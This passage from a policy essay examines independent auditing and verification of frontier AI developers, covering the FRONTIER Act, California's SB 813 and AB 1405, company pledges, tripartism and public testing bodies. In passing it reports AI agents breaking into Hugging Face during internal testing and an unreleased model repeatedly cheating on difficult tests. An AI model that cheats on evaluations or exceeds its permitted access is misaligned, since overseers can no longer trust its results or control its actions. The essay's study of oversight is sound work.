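He also thinks the law should apply to whole companies, including their research practices and the models they use only internally. He points out that developers update their models almost weekly, and that some legal thresholds based on computing power did not cover the first "reasoning" models, even though these were clearly at the frontier.

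The protection from lawsuits is the most questionable part of Ball's plan. A victim of misuse could not sue a certified developer for the harm, and suing is one of the few powers that people outside government have over these companies. The plan would therefore remove some of the power outsiders have to enforce the law, which tripartism would increase.

In January 2026, AVERI tried to define how thorough an audit should be by publishing a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors examine specific systems for a limited time, with limited access to confidential information, much as evaluators already did. Levels 2 and 3 require progressively deeper access and closer scrutiny of the whole company, so the auditor takes less on trust. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive its auditors, and could support an international treaty.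 AVERI recommended level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The scale is useful because a company can truthfully call a level 1 review an "independent audit" while the public imagines something close to level 4.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would write the evaluator model into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

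| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual audit |
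| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organization for ongoing assessment |

The annual audit tests whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. The auditor must know frontier model safety and gets access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer can, however, require the auditor to read documents on the premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

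An independent verification organization has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill defines this standard as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

This question is only partly technical. Suppose a verifier puts the chance that a model causes an accident killing 10,000 people at 1 in 1,000 a year, an average of ten deaths a year. Engineers are the right people to produce that estimate, but they have no special authority on whether faster drug research would justify the risk, or whether people who gain little from the model should have to bear it. Public-interest groups exist to argue about these questions, but the bill leaves the judgment largely to an organization that the developer hires.

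A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An earlier draft gave this job to the department's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Applicants would submit a plan describing their tests, their staff's qualifications and how they would keep their methods current. The Under Secretary could license them only after finding that they were independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

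A verifier would lose its license if it strayed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It would also lose the license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to document any problems they find.

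The bill's most specific conflict-of-interest rules cover the annual auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The Under Secretary would write the rules for licensed verifiers, and those rules must require verifiers to disclose their funding and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how independent the verifiers were, but each developer would still choose its own verifier.

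Verifiers would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

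The bill is much weaker when a problem is serious but not imminent. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day when a developer refuses access or doesn't respond to a report, but not when a developer responds and then leaves a recommended fix undone. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, though the bill sets no clear penalty for breaking them. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such problems early.

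The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill is aimed at. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI, and apply general laws to developers. The federal rules would be stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. But a state that thought the federal rules too weak couldn't add stricter ones in these areas, and advocacy groups like those behind SB 53 could no longer win such rules through state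 legislatures, as they have before.

The sponsors defend the bill in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte as a single national standard that applies to a handful of companies and spares startups. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes it because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. Industry critics have objected to what they call an "aggressive auditing regime".

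LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, which went to two House committees on 23 July. Congress had not passed any such rules by November. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### California's two laws and its expert group

California has already enacted a looser version. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, one on verification organizations and one on auditors more generally.

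Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, California's law on verification organizations. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom as the bill's source. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how organizations can apply for designation, what they must show, and when they should lose their designation. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. It must report every year on its methods and on any changes in funding that bear on its independence.

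No developer has to hire an independent evaluator. An earlier draft of the bill, available in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), contained something close to Ball's bargain. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

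The agency must set up working groups on standards, with members who include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it has to consult consumer, labor and civil society organizations only "as appropriate". Advocates therefore have no guaranteed place even in deciding what makes a good evaluator.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls AI companies need to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if they have a relationship likely to impair their objectivity. An earlier draft would also have banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit, which would have better discouraged auditors from going easy on a future employer.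 Individuals can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. A watchdog's staff could use this process to challenge a careless auditor, but it doesn't cover complaints about developers.

After the Hugging Face attack, Newsom decided these timetables were too slow. His executive order of 18 September moved the deadline for the verification criteria to May 2027 and for key work on the registry to December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom also sought advice from outside experts on stronger measures, such as requiring developers to host a verification organization in their labs (TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*).

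The expert group's four members were the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich and the former technology executive Jason Goldman. None represented a union or consumer association. Their recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would replace the voluntary system with a compulsory one. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, and developers would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

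The group wants California to license verifiers and revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or skill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also suggests that state officials might assign verifiers to companies so that developers couldn't pick lenient ones. Developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. A surcharge on auditors' fees would fund the CalCompute cluster, though this seems a poor way to encourage more auditing.

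Legislators can start introducing bills based on these ideas on 7 December. If the FRONTIER Act passed, its ban on new state obligations would probably block compulsory verification. SB 813 and AB 1405 would have a better chance of surviving, because they mostly regulate auditors and don't require developers to hire a verifier.

### The companies' pledges and the White House accord

Developers have also promised to let evaluators in without waiting for a law to require it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI said in October that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalizing contracts. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training instead of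 getting a few weeks with a finished one. But the pledges left open who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to. A company that wrote the contracts could settle all of this in its own favor.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It has four parts, which CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* sets out. Each company should:

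- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- have an internal team check that these controls work as intended;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check the same thing;
- give an independent committee of its board responsibility for overseeing the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The auditor's task is similar to the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, since it covers whether the company's controls work as the company intended. Nobody has to judge whether those controls are adequate, and the companies may well end up writing the standards for their own audits.

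The accord was still a change of policy. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, administration officials had distrusted the leading evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slowing AI development. A competent evaluator can also have views about how fast AI should advance, and someone must decide which experts to trust, so choosing experts over advocates doesn't keep politics out of the choice.

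### How evaluators compare with tripartism

Of the proposals described here, the FRONTIER Act would give evaluators the most specific legal powers, but still only part of what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public-interest groups.

| Right under tripartism | Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act | Public-interest group under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| All the regulator's information | Unredacted records, staff and systems of the developer it assesses | Published summary and redacted report |
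| A seat in negotiations | Recommends fixes and judges the developer's response, but has no seat when officials settle a case | None |
| The regulator's right to sue | None, but can refer violations to federal and state attorneys general | None, but can report an incident to the Under Secretary |

Supporters can reply that a verifier doesn't need the other two rights, because its license gives it authority and its published findings put pressure on everyone else. They can find a good argument for this in Ayres and Braithwaite's own model. In the earlier example with unequal stakes, if a verifier convinced officials that the harm was 36 and not 1, they would start to tolerate cheating at a degree of capture of 0.9 instead of 0.2. An evaluator with no right to sue could therefore overcome fairly serious capture just by showing officials how large the danger was.

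Under the bill, any state attorney general who signed up would also receive full reports and could sue over some violations. A developer would find it hard to win over all of them, and Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same reasoning to extra groups. But a federal case would freeze a state case about the same violation, so a lenient US Attorney General could hold the states back by filing a weak case.

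The reply is less convincing when the regulator already sides with the industry. Such a regulator could favor lenient verifiers when issuing licenses, or ignore an alarming report. Tripartism has a similar weakness if the state picks the group, but a group that answers to its own members can take the matter to court.

Competition among verifiers doesn't fix this, because their customers are the developers. Ball recognized the danger of a race to the bottom and included safeguards against it. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the threat of losing a license, but bad verification may go unnoticed for years. If a lenient verifier approved models that together carried a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, there would be a 90% chance of no catastrophe in five years. Near misses such as the Hugging Face attack are more common, and the Under Secretary could order a new assessment after one. Having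 the state assign verifiers, as California's experts suggest, would be a stronger safeguard because it would remove the reward for leniency.

Fathom wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but the FRONTIER Act would protect them from almost all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct. A verifier that was only careless could lose its license but would face no other penalty.

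Redactions would limit how much the published findings could help outside groups. Developers could black out trade secrets, security details and their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a category that could cover much of what a watchdog would want to check. Only government officials could request a review of an excessive redaction, and the reports held by the Commerce Department would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

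Public-interest groups and independent evaluators could work together. A licensed verifier could do much of the work that Ayres and Braithwaite thought the groups would need technical consultants to do. A law could let a few vetted people from a union or watchdog read the full reports in confidence, and let their organization sue if officials ignored a serious finding. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor California's two laws would do this.

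## The case against giving private groups public powers

A union would remain a private body even if it hired the best engineers in the field, yet tripartism would let it take a company to court in the public's name. Legal scholars have long questioned whether such groups serve the public, whether they can bargain on its behalf, and what entitles them to speak for it. Opponents of AI safety groups call them a clique trying to gain control of the technology. Some critics would instead strengthen the government and reserve public powers for it.

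### Groups have interests of their own

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, an early reply to Ayres and Braithwaite, appeared in *Critical Review* in 1993. It calls their arguments suggestive but holds that they don't take the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups" seriously enough. It argues that giving such groups regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

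A private group can put its own interests ahead of the public's without being bribed. The car rental companies that Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind for laws on car quality would press for cars that run well while they own them, but might care much less about faults that show up for the third owner. An association of companies that host AI models would want to keep other people's agents out of its members' systems, but it would probably fight any rule limiting which models its members could host.

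Ayres and Braithwaite can answer that their argument never relied on the group having good motives. The group can only contest a decision, and a judge still has to find that the firm broke the law. Firms and regulators have their own interests too. In Ayres and Braithwaite's bargaining example, a group that asks for too much offsets a firm that offers too little, whatever the group's reasons.

But this works only if the group's interests conflict with the firm's. In that example, the regulator asked for the required 100 and the firm for 80, so they settled at 90. A trade association whose members build products on the firm's models and want new models quickly might also ask for 80. The average of the three positions would then fall to about 87, and the public would be worse off than if the association had not taken part. Whoever picks the group has to know whether its interests conflict with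 the firm's on the matter in dispute, because a group that opposes a firm on security may side with it on the speed of releases.

### Bargaining for people who aren't watching

Tripartism also assumes that a group can bargain well for people who take no part in the bargaining. Seidenfeld (2000), in *Empowering stakeholders*, doubted this. Proposals to "reinvent" American regulation were popular at the time, and under them companies, officials and public-interest groups would work out rules together. Seidenfeld, a law professor, examined how interest groups work internally and then assessed three federal programs:

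- negotiated regulation, in which the interested parties draft a rule with the agency;
- citizen suits, in which private parties seek penalties for violations;
- the Environmental Protection Agency's Project XL, which let facilities replace some standard requirements with plans of their own.

All three had won overwhelming praise, but Seidenfeld found that none was truly collaborative. True collaboration would require participants to seek consensus instead of tactical advantage, and every significantly affected interest to have a representative. He concluded that collaboration works only in narrow conditions. The issue should be local, the groups should be willing to cooperate, and the representatives should answer to the people they represent. The mainstream beneficiaries must also be able to keep out fringe groups with reasons to wreck the process.

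The users of an AI model are spread around the world and can't easily tell whether their representatives negotiated a good deal over its security, whereas people who live beside a factory can tell whether theirs got the smell stopped. Suppose better bargaining would be worth $20 to each of 10 million people, or $200 million in total. Few of them would spend a weekend reading safety reports for $20, so the negotiators work almost unobserved. A developer with $200 million at stake can assign a whole team to the negotiations.

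Shutting out fringe groups would be difficult too. Ayres and Braithwaite thought groups became zealous largely because they were excluded, and in AI it is hard to say who the fringe is. A regulator might see a group that wanted to slow AI development as extreme, even though Anthropic's Dario Amodei himself called for a slowdown in September, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

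Still, frontier AI is closer to Seidenfeld's conditions than most national industries. He recommended experimenting with one facility at a time, and a regulator that supervises a handful of developers could do something similar, with the same few people meeting repeatedly. Tripartism also doesn't require consensus, because a public-interest group only has to recognize a bad deal and be able to challenge it. But most AI groups fail to meet the condition of accountability to the people they represent.

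### Who chose them?

American administrative law depends heavily on interest groups to make public participation work, but Seifter (2016) points out in *Second-Order Participation in Administrative Law* that no statute, court doctrine or executive order calls for anyone to check whom these groups speak for. A "citizen group" may have a thousand members, one member or none. It may follow its members' wishes, its leaders' judgment or a particular donor. Seifter calls what goes on inside a group "second-order participation".

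She finds that the groups that lobby best tend to have little member involvement or no members. Consulting members slows a group down, makes it harder to take a focused position and can put off donors. Tripartism could reduce member involvement further, since a group taking part in negotiations would have to respond quickly to offers that its members had never seen.

Whether a group needs members with a real say depends on why officials listen to it. It does if it is supposed to convey what the public wants. A group that supplies expertise or catches officials' mistakes can manage without them, but anyone judging its evidence needs to know about its funding and possible biases. Rather than exclude groups, Seifter would require member involvement only where a procedure depends on a group being representative, and disclosure elsewhere. Her article covers policymaking, not enforcement, but a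 right to sue in the public's name seems to need at least as much justification as a right to comment on a draft.

Public-interest groups working on AI mostly claim expertise. Before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, researchers and civil society organizations wrote to its leaders urging them to use those powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the letter, told Tech Policy Press that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. This advice is sensible regardless of how many members SaferAI has. It would be different if SaferAI were negotiating a settlement with OpenAI and had to decide how much risk Europeans should accept in return for faster access to a new model, because nobody has asked Europeans to give it that job.

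*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites a global survey by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. In the Carnegie survey in California, about three in four supported compulsory testing of advanced models. So a group that calls for testing is not pushing a fringe cause. But "wary" covers a parent worried about homework as well as an engineer worried about losing control of a model, and majority support for testing doesn't settle whether a particular release should wait three months. Negotiators spend most of their time on specific questions like that, which pollsters rarely ask.

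*The AI safety movement needs normies*, a sympathetic article in Transformer, also argues that the movement may need a broader base to get what it wants. More members would also help with Seifter's objection, provided that they could influence the group's positions.

The best reply on the groups' behalf is that without them, officials may hear only from companies. This applies even to a group with no members, which may represent the public poorly. Shapiro and Murphy (2013), in *Public Participation Without a Public*, review evidence that American public-interest groups take part in only some rulemakings, and that companies overwhelm them when they do. They think this probably biases the rules, but concede that the bias is hard to measure without an agreed standard of what the public interest requires.

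Shapiro and Murphy nonetheless reject Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy. If Congress paid for groups to challenge the government, it would have to decide which ones deserved the money. They also dislike making public decisions by bargaining. They want officials to listen to everyone, work through the evidence and give reasons for the policy they think best. On this view, officials who reach 100 by averaging 80, 100 and 120 have still made a deal, and if 100 is right, it is only by luck. Ayres and Braithwaite could reply that regulators and firms make deals in any case, so the choice is whether a third party takes part.

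### The charge of a closed network

The sharpest attack on AI safety groups is *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, an American organization that campaigns against online censorship. The foundation describes a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organizations produce and interpret alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidize journalists who cover the risks, and the resulting fear helps evaluators and regulators gain power. It compares the evaluators to the experts who once advised on disinformation, and fears that people who define a "safe" model will also influence what it tells users. Five days earlier, The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) had made a similar case against the evaluator METR.

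Some of the facts behind this case are right. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, and its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Hatheway, who admires METR's work, notes that it receives computing credits from the companies it works with. The Blaze, relying on the New York Post, adds that Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, was once Amodei's colleague and housemate. Christiano now leads AI safety work at the US government's testing center, and in a field this small the same people serve as founders, evaluators and officials.

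Other parts of the foundation's case are weaker. One of its main examples is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's reach, such as delaying his posts. The foundation itself describes these as alternatives to restoring or banning Trump's account, which Facebook had already suspended. Ovadya later joined a committee advising OpenAI on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in public participation. This role gave him a say in choosing research projects but no authority over which models OpenAI could release.

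The foundation also links METR to the federal government through RAND, a research organization that collaborates with METR and, according to the foundation, gets more than half its funding from the government. That share is plausible, because RAND has worked for the Pentagon since the 1940s, but federal money for RAND doesn't give officials control of METR. The foundation also criticizes METR's chief executive for her political views, which have no obvious bearing on whether METR read OpenAI's transcripts correctly. Safety organizations didn't produce the Hugging Face incident, which was public before any evaluator became involved.

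The worry about speech has a firmer basis in Europe than in the United States. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act concern catastrophes, and neither gives evaluators a say over political content. But tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the European Commission's list of serious risks includes mass manipulation of citizens, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. An official or evaluator who had to judge whether a model manipulates voters would come close to judging what content it may produce.

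METR's president, Chris Painter, describes the organization as accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard. That describes METR's purpose, but the public can't dismiss Painter or see most of what METR sees. METR's record is a better defense. It contradicted OpenAI's first account of why the agents broke into Hugging Face, and found that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on difficult tests. It has also questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, according to the newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The same post covers a public dispute between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin over a draft bill from Anthropic that would override much state law. These disagreements make it unlikely that the people involved are working together to give Anthropic a lenient overseer.

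Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator also fits the theory badly. It picked Accenture, a consulting firm, and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture's conflict of interest is commercial rather than ideological, and it is plainer than most of those the foundation describes.

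The remaining, narrower objection is that many evaluators come from the same circles and may share the same blind spots. Recruiting more widely and disclosing donors would help. Moving the work to the government would help less than one might expect, because the government would have to hire skilled testers from the same field.

### Letting the state do the work

Shapiro and Murphy call the government "the most important public interest group of all". They see an expert civil service that can check companies' claims for itself as the main defense against industry influence. Voters can also remove the politicians in charge of it, which answers much of the objection that nobody chose the people doing the job. Shapiro and Murphy admit that their plan may be unrealistic, since American politicians rarely suffer for attacking the bureaucracy.

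Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants to apply something like this to frontier AI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them more widely. Gottheimer's office welcomed the order the same day in its *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), but complained that a purely voluntary arrangement "lacks real teeth". In November, he argued that outside testers can help developers but have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

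The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would make reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to hand over information on its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model.

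If the government missed its deadline, though, the developer could go ahead. Suppose five developers each submitted four new or modified models a year, and each review took the full 60 days. The agency would need to run more than three reviews at once, all year, to keep up. If it had too few staff to finish on time, the compulsory review would amount to a two-month delay.

The bill also focuses on release. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so a review before release would have come too late to prevent it. European law has a similar gap. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes New York Times reporting that the attack fell into a murky area because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A separate bill from Gottheimer and Lawler, the Stop Rogue AI Act, comes closer to addressing the problem. It would have the National Institute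 of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents, according to CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*.

Senate negotiators have considered going further, with a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

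### What public bodies can manage

The United States has already improvised a form of state review. In June the White House told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6, and Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. Hashim pointed out in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that officials had no defined standard for what would make the model safe to release, but still thought it better for the government to act than to do nothing.

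The government's own testers had little to do with decisions to block AI models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, as highly skilled but sidelined. When the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among people the president listens to, including business leaders. The White House had removed the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June, officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

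Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the center had a new name but no permanent leader, and that officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Some people hoped this arrangement would bring the center more influence and money, while critics feared that the White House would soften the center's findings to please the industry. Either way, outsiders would need to read the assessments to tell whether officials had ignored them.

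The center is also short of money. It has received $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years. A House committee has approved a bill that would double this, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, says the center needs about $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

| Public body | Resources in 2026 | Power over developers |
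|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance | Can demand documents and access to models; the Commission can fine developers and restrict models |
| US testing center | $10 million a year | None of its own; tests models by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | About six to eight times the US center's budget and more than three times its staff | None of its own; tests models by agreement |

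The British institute has no power to compel anyone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have listed several vulnerabilities that it found in their recent models and none found by the American center. Transformer also credits the institute with more influence across government than the American center has. Skilled public testers can therefore achieve a good deal if they have money and political support.

The EU has the strongest powers. The figure of 36 staff covers only the AI Office's safety unit, which other counts put at 37, 38 or a little over 40. Henna Virkkunen, the EU technology commissioner, said in a reply that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the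 office, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all the new staff and the whole compliance team supervised general-purpose models, about 110 people would be doing that work, well below the 160 that Pour Demain recommends for 2030.

A small office can still send questions that companies are legally bound to answer, whereas they can ignore letters from a private watchdog. Within a month of gaining its powers, the office sent such questions to leading developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

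Hiring may be harder than raising money. According to Hashim, an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median American professor's salary in economics or philosophy. The companies also offer closer access to the technology than anyone else can. Public agencies, evaluators and advocacy groups all lose people to them, and Dean Ball, who proposed the private oversight bodies, has joined OpenAI. A government can at least offer experts legal authority over the companies, which a nonprofit can't.

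Hatheway objects to relying on the state for different reasons. She argues that intelligence agencies would concentrate on national security and might neglect privacy or the accuracy of information, and that a review that can't stop a release isn't meaningful oversight. She prefers a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, funded by government and philanthropy, with their own computing power. They would publish their results, which the National Security Agency seems unlikely to do. But without a new law, the institutes would have no more right to enter a company than METR has now.

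### What would change minds

Evidence could settle some of this disagreement. Seifter's argument implies that a group should disclose its members, its funders and how it decides its positions before anyone treats it as a representative. Seidenfeld's implies that the group should also show that the people it represents can hold its negotiators to account. It could do this by showing that its members had replaced its leaders after a bad settlement. Few AI groups are set up to let members do that.

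The groups' choice of targets is evidence of whether they form a clique. A watchdog that complained about Anthropic as readily as about xAI, and whose complaints a judge upheld, would be hard to dismiss as Anthropic's ally. A more direct test for evaluators would be to give the same transcripts to two teams with different funders and politics, then publicly compare their findings. The 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood would have been well suited to this.

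The case for tripartism would be weaker if public agencies finished their reviews on time, published what they found, and acted against companies that the government wanted to protect. Larger budgets could make the reviews timely, but publishing the findings and acting against those companies depend on whether officials are free to embarrass their own government. The American center lost its freedom to publish while its budget stayed the same.

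## What outside groups can see

The first right in tripartism would give a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator has. Neither Europe nor California grants anything close to this. Both collect a good deal of information about frontier models, but a watchdog or union mostly gets only what developers publish. Outsiders got some of the most revealing evidence of 2026 only through private agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

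### What developers publish and what they file

The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and nothing else. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on the risks of each new model, generally without redactions. They promise to publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

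Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law to protect trade secrets and confidential business information in the files they obtain, as well as the investigations themselves. This would bind outside experts too. METR, for example, provides technical assistance to the AI Office but couldn't pass a developer's secrets from that work to a consumer group. The article makes an exception for cases covered by EU trade secrets law, which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The exception helps people who already have a document, but it doesn't give anyone a right to obtain one.

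A group can still file a request under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission has to refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The group would have to argue that such an interest exists without having read the documents.

California makes more of this material public, including the safety frameworks. A large developer's report on each new model must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Because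 the documents are online, a watchdog in Brussels will often learn more about a developer's safety plans from them than from what European law makes public.

The reports that developers file with California's Office of Emergency Services are much harder to get. Under SB 53, the state's public records law doesn't cover incident reports or the regular summaries of risk from internal use, so outside groups can't obtain either by request. Officials may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature and other agencies. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymized, aggregated annual report on incidents. With so few developers, a watchdog would learn very little from a line such as "three incidents" about what had gone wrong or where. The law also lets any member of the public report an incident, so a union could file its own account of an attack, but it couldn't read the developer's.

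Some of this secrecy is justified, because attackers target even careful recipients of sensitive files. METR's *Updates* report that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the rules also cover much that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, such as how many incidents a company reported last quarter.

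### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) recounts the Commission's latest questions to the two companies. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

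A good watchdog would ask much the same questions. Outside groups know what the questions are because a Commission spokesperson described them to the press, but no group has a right to see the answers.

In an open letter to EU leaders, three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged the Commission to follow up its requests to companies with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about such things as computing use and test results. The request for verification is sound whatever the companies replied. The call for enforcement is harder to judge, because whether a fine is justified depends on those replies, which the nonprofits had no right to read. Ayres and Braithwaite expected groups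 denied such information to become more adversarial.

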